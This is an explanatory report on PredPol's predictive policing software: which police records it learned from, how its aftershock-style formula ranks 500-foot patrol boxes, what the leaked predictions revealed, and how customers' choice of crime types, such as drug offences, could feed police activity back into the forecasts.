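# PredPol and similar predictive policing systems: what is known about their data and their use

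## What is predictive policing software, and which police records can it learn from?

Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crime is likely to occur, or who is likely to be involved in it. American police departments began using it around the start of the 2010s, mostly to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, a company and program that grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was among the best known. Supporters presented it as an objective way to assign scarce officers, while critics expected it to send them back to the neighbourhoods they already policed most heavily. Who is right depends a good deal on which records the software learned from, since a police department keeps several kinds and creates them in quite different ways.

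### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

A place-based prediction is a forecast of where and when crime will occur. PredPol presented these predictions as squares of about 500 by 500 feet on a map, each for one patrol shift, and advised officers to spend any free time during the shift inside them. It calculated the squares using a method drawn from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, explained the reasoning at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). He described some property crimes as "contagious", meaning that one burglary makes another more likely nearby soon afterwards. The same group may come back, or neighbouring buildings may be easy to enter for the same reason as the first.

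Person-based prediction scores or lists people thought likely to commit crimes or be victims of them. For example, according to The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, Chicago's Strategic Subject List used an algorithm to pick out people at risk of becoming victims or perpetrators of gun violence, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained the database in 2017.

Forecasts about places and forecasts about people need different records. A forecast for a street corner can be made from the date, location and type of past crimes, the three variables PredPol used. A score for a person requires records that name them, and a report of an unsolved burglary names only the victim.

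### One burglary and one drug sale

When someone breaks into a house and steals a laptop, whether the police record the crime depends first on whether the householder reports it. Householders may call the police because they want to claim on their insurance, or not bother because they doubt they will get the laptop back. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates how much crime goes unreported through a victimisation survey, which asks people about crimes they suffered, including those they never reported. By its figures for 2020, which The Markup cites, victims reported fewer than a third of property crimes and about 40 percent of violent ones.

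If the householder calls 911, the call-taker creates a record known as a call for service, which lists the time, the address and a rough category based on what the caller says. At this point, no one has confirmed that a crime took place. A dispatcher then sends a car, and the dispatch log records which unit went, when it arrived and how it closed the call.

After looking at the door, the officer may write a crime report for burglary, record theft or criminal damage instead, or decide that no crime took place and write nothing. Any crime report goes into the records management system, the police database from which PredPol drew its data. Counting rules can also affect which offences are recorded. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, follow an FBI rule that counts only the most serious offence in an incident. The Markup points out that if the intruder had killed the occupant, the file would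 show a murder and no burglary.

The police create an arrest record last, and only if they identify a suspect and decide to take that person into custody. Most burglaries never lead to an arrest, so a reported burglary usually leaves only a call record, a dispatch entry and a crime report.

Now suppose that on the same afternoon, two streets away, one person sells another a small bag of cocaine. Both wanted the exchange, so neither will call 911. A neighbour might call about men hanging around a doorway, and that would create a call for service. But the call-taker would probably log it as suspicious persons, and the sale would be over before a police car arrived.

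Police usually record a drug sale because an officer went looking for it, by watching a corner, stopping and searching someone, or arranging an undercover purchase. The officer or a commander chooses the street, and the officer then chooses whom to stop and whether what turns up is worth a charge. The same officer tends to produce the crime report and the arrest record together. Both are officer-initiated records, meaning that they exist because an officer found or chose to act on something without a call from the public. A map of recorded drug sales therefore largely shows where officers looked for them, and it omits sales on streets where no officer looked.

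The Markup read police reports on arrests made in areas that PredPol had marked. In some neighbourhoods, the arrests seemed mostly to follow calls for service. In others, many were of what the reporters called the "curious cop" variety, where an officer on patrol made the first contact without being prompted by a crime report.

The contrast has exceptions. An officer may come across a break-in in progress, and a resident may complain about a drug house repeatedly until the police act. The dispatch log also contains more than the public's calls, because officers radio in what they are doing and dispatchers record it. The Markup learned from the Plainfield police that their record of officers' visits to PredPol's squares was created this way. So if an analyst asks a department for "911 data" and receives the whole dispatch log, it will include entries initiated by officers unless someone has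 filtered them out. A few records start with neither a caller nor an officer. For example, one catch-all category in Plainfield's crime reports included alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunfire.

### What "crime data" can mean

Vendors, police and journalists all use "crime data" for any of these records. Ferguson warned the workshop that a forecast's results would differ depending on whether it drew on calls for service, arrests or all reported crimes, according to the National Academies proceedings, because who reports crimes, which crimes get reported and when the police make arrests all vary. Phillip Goff, who co-founded the Center for Policing Equity, a nonprofit that studies bias in policing, told The Markup, "There's no such thing as crime data." He meant that there is only reported crime data, and that the difference between the two is huge.

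A crime report is a police record that a crime occurred. It does not require an arrest, and it may start with a victim, a witness or an officer. Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that the company used crime data "as reported to the police by the victims themselves", and added that someone whose house is burgled or whose car is stolen is likely to file a report. That is how burglary reports usually begin, but it is not true of all crime reports. Experts and police told The Markup that the automatic feed of crime reports that departments set up for PredPol included both incidents reported by the public and incidents reported by officers.

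Crime reports from Plainfield illustrate the mixture. The city released its reports for late February to mid-December 2018, and 3,066 remained after The Markup removed those with unclear or out-of-town addresses. Seven categories made up more than 80 percent of them. These included larceny, simple assault, criminal mischief and fraud, which a victim might well report, but also possession of marijuana and possession of opium, cocaine or heroin, which victims do not report. The files did not show whether a given incident had come from a member of the public or from an officer on patrol.

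It therefore matters both whether a system learned from crime reports or arrests and which event types, or categories of crime, the department chose to have predicted. MacDonald drew a distinction close to the one between the burglary and the drug sale. He wrote that PredPol told new clients to leave out event types "without clear victimization that can include officer discretion", such as drug offences. So the company and its critics agree that some crime reports reflect police choices more than others, but they disagree about how far the records PredPol actually used were free of that problem.

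### PredPol from 2011 to 2023

According to The Markup, PredPol's later co-founders, P. Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, worked with burglary detectives from the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) on an algorithm to predict property crime. The connection began when Bill Bratton, then the LAPD's chief, sent a lieutenant to UCLA to look for research that might help fight crime. The lieutenant found Brantingham, an anthropologist whose early work modelled how ancient people settled the Tibetan plateau, and whose parents had pioneered the study of geography and crime. National Science Foundation grants of more than $1.7 million paid for the academic research.

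PredPol came out in 2011. Between 2012 and 2014, UCLA Ventures and two executives from the headset manufacturer Plantronics invested $3.7 million in the company. Around the same time, the US Department of Justice was encouraging police to experiment with prediction, and several PredPol clients, including the LAPD, received its grants. Ferguson told the workshop that early place-based tools focused on burglary and theft, then expanded to gun crime, robbery and assault.

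The LAPD stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing budget constraints. In March 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica and shifted towards monitoring officers on patrol. By then, MacDonald called "predictive policing" a misnomer. Of the 38 American agencies whose predictions The Markup analysed that year, only 15 were still customers, and two of those said they were paying for software they no longer used.

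On 8 August 2023, Ralph Clark, chief executive of PredPol's competitor SoundThinking, told investors that his firm was negotiating to acquire PredPol's patents and move PredPol's customers to its own patrol-planning product (*SSTI Q2 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023). SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter and used that name itself until April, had already hired PredPol's engineers. That autumn, *Wired* reported that PredPol planned to cease operations at the end of 2023, and The Markup found that the transfer of subscribers and some intellectual property was under way. Sam Klepper, a senior vice president at SoundThinking, wrote that the firm had no interest in the source code behind PredPol's predictions and did not buy it.

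### Where the public evidence comes from

Outsiders never had that source code. What they know about PredPol, beyond the company's own statements, comes from four kinds of evidence.

The founders' academic papers describe the method and report tests of it. The models in these papers may differ from the product in some details, and the company has distanced itself from at least one of the papers. MacDonald called a 2018 paper by a team that one of the founders led "an academic study conducted independently of PredPol".

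Official reviews draw on internal police records that outsiders rarely see. The inspector general who oversees the LAPD, for instance, examined logs of how long officers stayed at predicted locations but could not determine whether the software was effective.

Public records requests can produce contracts, arrest files and crime reports, but they often produce little. The Markup made more than 100 requests to 43 agencies. Eleven supplied arrest data, and only two, Plainfield and Portage, Michigan, provided every type of record it requested.

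PredPol's predictions became available by accident. A page on the LAPD's public website listed PredPol reporting areas, with links to PredPol's cloud storage on Amazon Web Services, which required no password. Journalists at Gizmodo found the storage, which held tens of thousands of documents for dozens of police departments. The typical report was a one-page map with a list of addresses, each marking the centre of a square that officers should patrol during a particular shift. The underlying code gave the date, time and location.

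Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded the stored predictions on 8 June 2020 and again on 31 January 2021, for a total of 7.8 million predictions covering 70 jurisdictions. (Their news story gives 7.4 million, the number in storage on the second date; the larger figure seems to combine the two downloads.) One client had used PredPol to forecast oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field, and another to forecast protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept only US city and county agencies that had at least six months of predictions and whose use of the software they had confirmed through contracts, press coverage or the agencies themselves. They also removed predictions dated outside an agency's period of use. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies, from February 2018 to January 2021.

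The files may not include every client. Contracting records suggest that Lakewood, Washington, used PredPol in the same years, but the city does not appear in the files. A more serious limit for studying bias is that the files show only where PredPol directed officers, which the reporters found was disproportionately to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. They do not include the crime reports the software used or show whether any officer went.

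The reports' authenticity is not in serious doubt. MacDonald disparaged an analysis based on reports "found on the internet", but he did not dispute where they came from, and the company acknowledged that they "appeared to be generated by PredPol". He called the data "incomplete", without explaining how, and "erroneous", for two reasons. First, the department in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received extra predictions. The reporters kept these because the department had received them. Second, MacDonald said that for at least 20 departments the storage included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after the client stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions with the wrong dates for 20 of its 38 departments, so this complaint mostly concerns material that was never in the analysis. The reporters offered to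 share their dates so that MacDonald could check them. He proposed instead that they drop the files and run the software, free of charge, on publicly available crime data. They declined, and he did not answer their later emails.

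## How does PredPol turn past crime reports into patrol boxes?

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest published account of PredPol's method. It compares the forecasts with those of human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of its seven authors, Mohler and Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and five of the seven held stock in the company. PredPol's patents describe much of the same method and include some steps that the paper omits.

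### From the records management system to roll call

In the trials, a small program ran on the police department's own server alongside the records management system. Once an hour, it encrypted any new crime reports of the chosen types and sent the address, date, time and type of each crime to cloud servers. PredPol listed the same items, plus a case number, in a blog post that Santa Cruz Tech Beat also published as *Five Common Myths About PredPol* (2019).

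The exact time of a crime is not always known. Someone who returns from a weekend away may know only that their home was burgled between Friday and Sunday. PredPol accepted a time range in such cases, but its formula requires a single time for each crime, and Mohler and colleagues do not explain how the software got one from the range.

The cloud servers then used Google's geocoding service to turn each address into map coordinates. When The Markup tried the same service on Plainfield's crime reports, it often returned coordinates that were plainly wrong, or hundreds or thousands of feet from where other services put the address. The reporters checked or placed hundreds of addresses by hand. Since a prediction box is about 500 feet across, an error of that size would assign a burglary to the wrong box. Mohler and colleagues do not describe any check for such errors.

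The software divided each policing area into a grid of cells measuring 150 metres (492 feet) on each side, which PredPol rounded to 500 feet. (The Los Angeles inspector general described a box as a "500 square foot area", but it is close to 250,000 square feet, or nearly six acres.) The researchers chose 150 metres because it matched a city block in Foothill, a Los Angeles police division, and they used the same size everywhere else. They could have calculated the best size from the data. With more data, the best cells would generally have been smaller, but officers find it harder to patrol many small areas than a few large ones.

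At 4 a.m. each day, the software refitted its model to the previous 365 days of crime reports and scored every cell for each shift. The 20 highest-scoring cells became the prediction boxes. In Foothill, which covers about 119 square kilometres, the software chose them from roughly 5,300 cells. Before each shift, commanders logged in to a website and printed a map of the boxes with a list of the nearest cross-streets, which officers received at roll call. New crime reports arrived hourly but did not affect the boxes until the next daily run.

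### The aftershock formula

The scores come from an epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. Seismologists use such models to describe how one earthquake raises the chance of others soon afterwards. Applied to crime, the model gives each cell n a rate, λ, which is the number of crimes to expect there per day at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The rate in a cell equals its background rate plus θω·exp(−ω × days since the crime) for each past crime in that cell.

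The background rate, μ, is the number of crimes per day to expect in the cell even if nothing has happened there lately. It represents the lasting risk from features of the place, such as a badly lit car park. The software estimates μ from the number of crimes recorded in the cell over the past year. It has no information about the features themselves.

The rest of the formula covers aftershocks. Each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that is largest at first and then decays. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. If θ is below one, every chain of follow-on crimes eventually dies out. A larger ω makes the effect fade faster, and the average delay between a crime and one it triggers is 1/ω days.

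The sum includes only crimes in the same cell. If a grid line runs down the middle of a street, a burglary on one side adds nothing to the rate on the other. Santitissadeekorn and colleagues (2018) describe ETAS as a model in which a crime raises the rate "in that same or nearby areas", but the 2015 formula has no term for neighbouring cells.

To use the formula, the software needs a value of μ for each cell and values of θ and ω for the whole area. Crime reports do not show which burglaries were aftershocks and which were fresh, so the software cannot find these values by counting. Instead, it uses expectation-maximisation, a procedure that starts from a rough guess and improves it by alternating between two steps.

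In the expectation step, the software calculates for each crime the probability that it was a background event and the probability that each earlier crime in the cell triggered it. These probabilities are each source's share of the rate when the crime happened. If the background accounted for a quarter of the rate when a burglary happened, the burglary has a one in four chance of being a background event.

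In the maximisation step, the software treats those probabilities as fractions of a crime and recalculates the three values. θ becomes the triggered share of all crimes. ω becomes one divided by the average delay between linked crimes, with likelier links counting for more. μ becomes the number of background crimes in the cell divided by the number of days in the data. (The paper's printed formula for μ adds up the crimes in all cells, but the text makes clear that each cell has its own background rate.) The new values change the probabilities, so the software repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. This takes roughly 10 to 50 rounds, according to PredPol's patent *Event forecasting system* (2017).

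The patent adds two adjustments that the paper does not mention. The first deals with repeat crimes at exactly the same address, which can distort the fit. The second ignores any link between crimes in the same cell within an hour of each other. Without it, a thief who breaks into several cars in quick succession would push up the estimate of ω so far that the model would describe aftershocks that end before any patrol could respond.

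The model also needs enough crime reports to fit. PredPol suggests in the patent that accurate estimates take something like 1,000 crimes for an area about 10 kilometres across, which a quiet town may not have. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that when police in Elgin, Illinois, told the company that their officers doubted the predictions, it replied that its software might not work especially well in places with few crimes.

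### A worked example

Mohler and colleagues do not report the values of θ and ω that they obtained, so the numbers here are illustrative. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, each burglary sets off 0.3 more on average, with an average delay of ten days. A new burglary immediately adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 per day to the cell's rate, and this boost halves about every seven days.

Cell A has a background rate of 0.05 crimes per day and no recent crime, so its rate is 0.05. Cell B has a lower background rate, 0.02, but had burglaries one day ago and five days ago. The more recent burglary adds 0.03 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, and the older one adds 0.03 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.018. B's total rate is about 0.065, so it ranks above A.

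If nothing more happens in either cell, B stays ahead of A for about four days. After ten quiet days, the two burglaries together add only about 0.017 to B's rate, which is then about 0.037, well below A's.

When B's latest burglary happened, the earlier one was four days old and was adding about 0.020 to the rate, almost the same as the background. When fitting the model, the software would therefore count the latest burglary as half a background crime and half an aftershock. Spread over 365 days, half a crime adds about 0.0014 per day to B's background rate. A burglary report therefore affects the ranking through both a boost to the cell that fades over several weeks and a small addition to its background rate that lasts until the report drops out of the data a year later.

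A crime is unlikely in even a high-ranking box on any given shift. At a rate of 0.065 crimes per day, the chance of at least one in 12 hours is about 3 percent. A sample box in PredPol's patent has a probability of about 2 percent for a whole day. Most cells score far lower. Southwest Division in Los Angeles had about nine of the targeted crimes a day during the trials, or about 0.006 per cell on average. The trial software picked the top 20 cells however low their scores were, so it produced 20 boxes even on quiet days.

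### How much the boxes move

In the trials, the boxes mostly stayed in the same places from day to day, although the aftershock analogy suggests they would follow crime around a city. Mohler and colleagues found that in Southwest, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, 75 percent after 15 days and 62 percent after 30. The human analyst tended to place boxes around recent crimes, and 27 percent of those boxes were in the same place the next day and 3 percent after 30 days.

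This suggests that the background rate strongly influenced where the boxes went. Slow-fading aftershocks could also keep boxes in place for a while, so this is hard to confirm without the fitted values of θ and ω. PredPol's later output looks similar, though. The Markup counted 23,760 predictions for Plainfield in under ten months of 2018, at only about 360 locations, an average of about 66 per location.

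Setting the aftershock part of the formula to zero leaves a ranking of cells by how much crime the police recorded in each over the past year. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge this, describing maps of chronic hotspots as a "submodel" of their formula. In a later patent, also titled *Event forecasting system*, PredPol dismissed the mapping of past crime as "rear view mirror" policing and claimed that its own system "tells law enforcement what is coming". But both methods use only past crime reports. ETAS adds a systematic way to decide how much weight to give last week's crimes relative to last year's.

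### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not use race, income or any other information about the people who live in a cell. PredPol's data requirements for a trial with the New York Police Department are consistent with this. According to the Brennan Center (2021), a law and policy institute, PredPol required the type of crime (excluding sexual offences and crimes against minors), the date and time, and the coordinates. The department had told PredPol by email that vendors "can (and probably should)" add outside data, such as census figures.

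PredPol's software has no race field, so it cannot treat two cells differently because of one. But location is one of its few inputs, and in a segregated city, location is closely correlated with race. If police records overstate crime in some neighbourhoods relative to others, the scores will too. The formula therefore does not support PredPol's claim, quoted in The Markup (2021), that the absence of race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other predictive systems.

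λ is a rate of reported crime, not of all crime. If two blocks each have ten burglaries a year, but residents report six in the first and three in the second, the first block will have roughly twice the background rate. If residents of the second block then start reporting six as well, perhaps because the police have introduced an online form, its λ will rise just as it would if burglary had doubled.

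Police activity can also raise a cell's predicted risk. Suppose officers spend a week on one block and write up two offences that nobody would have reported. If the department has included that type of offence, each report raises the cell's risk as much as a victim's report would. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website describes the model's data as including both incidents that police discovered and incidents that residents reported. The formula does not distinguish between them. The number of each kind that reached PredPol depended largely on which event types customers chose.

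The formula also does not include where officers have been. Mohler and colleagues point out that police may interrupt a chain of aftershocks, which the model does not account for. They suggest that future versions could include patrol times and locations, to "close the feedback loop between officers, criminals, and the algorithms". They were concerned that patrols deter crime and so reduce reports. Patrols can also increase reports by finding offences, which is why there is concern that predictions could reinforce themselves.

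### What is published and what is not

PredPol has made the mathematics of its algorithm public rather than its code, though The Markup calls the algorithm "open-source". Together, the 2015 paper and the patents describe the formula, the fitting steps, the cell size and the data pipeline. A competent programmer could use them to build a working version of the trial software, which may differ from what customers later used.

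The patents do not establish what software PredPol ran in production. PredPol's lawyers had good reason to draft them broadly, and the patents allow for "other predictive algorithms" in place of ETAS. They also describe features beyond those used in the trial. The software could model each type of crime separately, then add up the probabilities for whichever types the user selected. It could also count past crimes by hour to mark the riskiest times of day, which the basic formula does not cover.

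Public documents give different figures for how much past crime data PredPol uses. The trials used 365 days, a figure that Mohler and colleagues say they chose "subjectively", though in line with other studies. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes an algorithm that analyses ten years of crime data. A copy of PredPol's product description on Stella Polaris, an online technology directory, gives "ideally 2 to 5 years" for training the algorithm for a new city. PredPol may have stored ten years of reports and fitted the model to fewer, or it may have changed the design after the trials, but the public documents do not explain the difference.

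The length of the data window matters because a report counts towards the background rate, μ, for as long as it stays in the data. With the illustrative values above, a burglary's aftershock effect has almost vanished after two months. Take a block that had 36 burglaries in 2010 and none afterwards. In a 2019 run with 365 days of data, its background rate would be zero. With ten years of data, it could be nearly 0.01 per day, which is above the average for a cell in Southwest during the trials. A long window would therefore also carry forward any old habits in how police recorded crime.

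Customers' settings varied too. In Plainfield, PredPol made separate predictions for four groups of crimes, averaging about 80 boxes a day over four overlapping shifts that the police department had defined. By 2022 some customers did not receive algorithmic boxes. The Markup obtained a pitch to the police in San Ramon, California, that offered three tiers of service, of which only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest tier, which, like the middle one, let the department pick its own patrol locations.

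PredPol's production code may now be harder to find than it was while the company was operating. SoundThinking planned to build some of PredPol's algorithms into its own systems, but Sam Klepper told The Markup that SoundThinking had not bought the crime prediction code. If so, an auditor could not get that code from SoundThinking.

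## Was PredPol trained on arrests, 911 calls or crime reports?

PredPol was trained mainly on crime reports. Arrest records and raw 911 logs were not standard inputs, although at least one large customer added one type of call for service. Police decisions could still shape the predictions, because officers as well as victims can start a crime report. How much they did depended largely on which event types each customer chose, and a few chose drug offences.

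### The data PredPol asked for

In 2015 the New York Police Department invited vendors to test their forecasts on its data without pay, and asked each one to list the data it needed. PredPol's reply is in NYPD (2015), correspondence that the department released after the Brennan Center sued. Larry Samuels, then PredPol's chief executive, signed a one-page list asking for the type, time and place of each crime over at least three years. He noted that departments normally store these in their records management system. The police could give the type in words or as an internal code with a key.

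Other company documents list more fields, such as the case number in the blog post on Santa Cruz Tech Beat, but these add little information about the crime itself. PredPol's website listed five "data points", according to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Third Party Vendors* (2021). The fifth, which was optional, was the date the police last changed the record, which PredPol wanted so that it could identify reclassified crimes. That request makes more sense for crime reports, which police revise as they learn more, than for a log of what callers said.

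Documents from individual departments are consistent with this. The news outlet Vice obtained the configuration file for Merced, California, through a public records request. According to its article *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software*, the data included the exact address, date and time of each crime, a description of it and some "other data points". Brantingham's slides for the New York police, *PredPol is not a Black Box*, also show the data feed starting at the records management system.

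Some of the company's marketing seems to conflict with such a short list of inputs. A PredPol document that Vice obtained from Tacoma, Washington, says the boxes depend "only" on the type, time and place of past incidents, but also that the software considers "environmental factors". A training guide quoted in MuckRock's *PredPol manual offers a look into the world of policing pre-crime* also mentions "environmental data". PredPol probably meant that each cell's background rate captured the environment indirectly.

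None of the published lists includes a field for arrests or for who started the report.

### How far the reports came from victims

PredPol also claimed in the blog post that it collected its information "directly from the victim of the crime itself". When The Markup asked MacDonald why some neighbourhoods received more boxes than others, he similarly replied that "the people who lived in those locations were reporting crimes at a higher rate".

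This is roughly right for burglary and car theft but not for all of PredPol's data, which experts and police told The Markup was mixed. MacDonald's point about residents also does not always hold, because someone whose car is broken into at a shopping centre may live miles away. The Markup found that a significant number of the predictions for Farmers Branch, Texas, fell on places like shopping-centre car parks and sports fields.

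Some of the evidence from Elgin, Illinois, is hard to interpret. Police there made 121 arrests at Buena Vista, a complex of 111 low-income homes, between January 2018 and mid-October 2020. Many were for domestic abuse, and others were for outstanding warrants or minor offences such as trespassing. The Markup, paraphrasing deputy chief Adam Schuessler, reports that "those incidents, along with 911 calls, fed the algorithm".

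That could mean Elgin sent PredPol its arrest records and dispatch log, but it would also fit an ordinary feed of crime reports. A domestic assault may produce a 911 call, then a crime report, then an arrest, and Schuessler may have been describing the same incident at different stages. PredPol predicted burglaries, vehicle crimes, robberies and violent crimes at Buena Vista, so a report of a domestic assault could have raised the complex's score as a violent crime. Under the published formula, an arrest on an old warrant should not have counted unless Elgin had filed it under one of those headings.

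Outside accounts often blur the same distinction. At the National Academies workshop, Ferguson said that an early tool inspired by seismology, a description that fits PredPol, used calls for service but not arrest data. He agreed with the company about arrests, but the company's own lists of its data don't include calls for service. In an article about Elgin's PredPol manual, Vice described the input as historical crime data, then wrote that the software sent police to neighbourhoods "where arrests for street crimes" had occurred.

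### A customer that included calls for service

PredPol used calls for service in at least one place. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Until November 2019, PredPol generated its day-shift boxes there from records of vehicle break-ins, vehicle theft, robbery and aggravated assault, and from calls for service about shots fired. Residents or officers could make those calls, which rarely became crime incidents in the data.

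Patrols could influence later predictions through shots-fired calls. Jabri compared boxes that officers received with similar ones that PredPol calculated but did not deliver. Sending officers a box increased shots-fired calls there by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, a large effect compared with an average of 0.49. Residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby, or officers may have heard the shots and called them in. Either way, more calls from a block would raise its score even if no more shots had been fired there.

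Jabri's data also show that PredPol could exclude an offence if it was a duplicate, if the gap between its start and end times was too long, or if its address did not convert properly into coordinates. This filter is missing from the company's lists. It would remove some of the vaguest reports, such as a burglary at some point during a long holiday, but it might not catch an address that the mapping service had matched to the wrong place with high confidence.

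### Drug offences and sexual assault

PredPol's advice to new customers not to predict drug crimes is the company's main safeguard against its software learning from police choices. The leaked predictions show that four agencies predicted drug crimes anyway between 2018 and 2021: Boone County, Indiana; Niles, Illinois; Piscataway, New Jersey; and Clovis, California. Clovis also predicted sexual assaults, as did Birmingham, Alabama, and Fort Myers, Florida. In all, six of the 38 agencies used PredPol for crimes the company said it advised against.

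Piscataway received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences over the 828 days covered by The Markup's data for the town, or between 11 and 12 a day. Many of its other predictions were labelled "DUI/DWI/Traffic" and fell on major roads. Police often detect drink-driving and traffic offences by stopping drivers, so these seem to fit MacDonald's description of event types to avoid, although the label may also have covered crashes that the public reported. Jabri found suggestive evidence that patrols in PredPol boxes increased recorded traffic incidents. If so, a department that feeds traffic offences into the software could create some of the data used for its next predictions.

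Thomas Mosier, Piscataway's police chief, told The Markup that he did not recall any instructions about crime types to avoid. This is weak evidence that PredPol never gave any, because someone else seems to have been in charge when Piscataway set up the system. Mosier said he knew it was "a useless tool" when he took over as chief. The other agencies declined to comment or ignored the question.

When The Markup raised the drug predictions with MacDonald, he said that if agencies "decide to add other event types later that is up to them". So the safeguard was advice that customers could ignore. PredPol could have noticed when they did, because it generated the predictions and stored them in its own cloud.

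The company's earlier documents suggest the advice was less firm. Samuels's 2015 list excluded sexual offences and crimes against minors but did not mention drugs. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice, included drug crime among the types PredPol sought to predict. According to Vice, officers could also ask the software to "look for" disorderly conduct, vandalism or graffiti. One screen from Modesto, California, directed an officer looking for burglary and disorderly conduct to a particular home address. It listed 4 assaults, 3 drug offences, 30 burglaries and 42 cases of disorderly conduct in the past 180 days. The screen may have shown some of these only as background, so it does not prove that the drug offences affected the prediction.

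PredPol had its own reasons to include minor offences in those years. MacDonald told Vice that from 2012 to 2014 the company's best-practice guide recommended "broken windows" policing, which concentrates on minor disorder in the hope of preventing serious crime. He said the company removed the recommendation in about 2015, after studies cast doubt on the effects of this kind of policing and some communities came to see it as unfair. Brantingham's slides, which include results from July 2015, still listed broken windows policing among the approaches officers could use in a box. PredPol may have begun advising against including drug offences after this change, but MacDonald did not say when the advice started.

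A well-known simulation ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply, says that the argument drawn from the simulation did not depend on drug crime or on PredPol. The leaked files show that PredPol did predict drug crime for at least four customers, so the objection was wrong in those cases.

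MacDonald's reason for leaving out drug offences does not apply to sexual assault, because it has a clear victim and officers do not usually discover it on patrol. Samuels did not explain the exclusion in the 2015 list. Privacy is one possible reason, since an exact address and time could identify a victim. The data would also have a different weakness from drug records, because they would miss unreported assaults wherever officers patrolled.

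### One program with many settings

The event types varied so much between departments that two could buy the same software and effectively run different systems. The table gives some of the documented settings, though the list may be incomplete for most of these customers.

| Customer | Event types it is known to have predicted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, as of 2019 | Vehicle theft; burglary and theft from vehicles | Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General |
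| Unnamed jurisdiction, day shift, until November 2019 | Vehicle break-ins, vehicle theft, robbery, aggravated assault, shots-fired calls | Jabri |
| Jacksonville, Texas | Assault, vehicle burglary | The Markup |
| Grass Valley, California | Assaults, weapons crimes, commercial burglaries, car accidents | The Markup |
| Piscataway, New Jersey | Drug offences, drink-driving and traffic | The Markup |
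| Clovis, California | Drug offences, sexual assault | The Markup |

Of these departments, Los Angeles used PredPol for the narrowest range of crimes. It had also predicted burglaries of buildings during the trials, but by 2019 it used PredPol only for vehicle crime. Owners have good reason to report a stolen car, so the company's claim about victims is strongest here.

Grass Valley combined all four of its listed event types in a single prediction, and The Markup found that nearly every agency mixed fundamentally different crimes this way. MacDonald defended the practice, saying several types of crime can concentrate in the same hotspots. Christopher Herrmann, a criminologist at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, disagreed: "The serial shoplifter isn't going to start stealing cars." The Markup also cites a Philadelphia study that found little overlap between hotspots for different crimes,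 and a 2013 RAND Corporation book that advised against mixing crime types.

Mixing crime types affects bias as well as accuracy. Suppose two blocks each had 12 reported burglaries last year, and officers on extra patrols also wrote 12 reports for drug possession on one of them. If the department predicts only burglary, and the timing of the burglaries is similar, both blocks will have a background rate of about 0.033 crimes a day. If it predicts burglary and drug offences together, the rate for the block with extra patrols doubles to about 0.066, so that block is much more likely to get a box. The software would then send officers back there partly because they had patrolled there before, even though burglary was no more common there.

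### Why the settings need different audits

An auditor of a burglary-only setting mainly needs to know how much victims' reporting habits and officers' recording decisions have distorted the burglary count. The auditor could compare police figures with a victimisation survey or insurance claims. Arrest data would be a poor check because most burglaries do not lead to an arrest.

An auditor checking a drug-crime setting must first find out where officers spent their time, because recorded drug offences depend heavily on where officers looked. Health surveys can give an independent estimate of drug use, though they may not show where people buy or carry drugs. The Markup cites the National Survey on Drug Use and Health as showing that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. In Piscataway, police arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the per-capita rate of white people.

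Counting the drug offences officers later recorded in the boxes is a poor way to test the drug predictions. If officers search more people inside the boxes, they will probably find more drugs there, and the predictions will look accurate even if drugs are just as common elsewhere. The same test is less misleading for burglary, but a patrol may prevent a burglary and make a good prediction look bad. Consistent with this difference, Jabri found that patrols in the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime but increased shots-fired calls, and concluded that the direction of any feedback loop depends on which crimes a department predicts.

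With a mixed setting like Grass Valley's, the final map would not show whether a box was there because of burglaries, weapons offences or car accidents. An auditor would have to recalculate the boxes for each event type separately.

### The share of reports that officers started

No public document gives the share of officer-initiated records in any PredPol customer's feed, and neither the leaked predictions nor Plainfield's crime reports reveal it. The share was probably small for vehicle theft in Los Angeles and large for drug offences in Piscataway, judging by how police usually record those crimes. Upturn's *Predictive Policing Systems* notes that almost no vendor specifies whether its crime data include arrests or come only from calls for service.

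A department could probably work out what share of its own reports began with a call from the public. PredPol took a case number with each report, so the department could look up that case in its dispatch log and check whether a member of the public had called before an officer became involved. It would also need a dated record of its event types, because the map label could stay the same when they changed. When the jurisdiction in Jabri's study added residential and commercial burglary in November 2019, the maps kept the label "All Crimes", and officers had no obvious sign of the change. Such broad labels could also hide drug offences, so the four agencies that The Markup identified as predicting drug offences may not have been the only ones.

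## What data do other predictive policing systems use?

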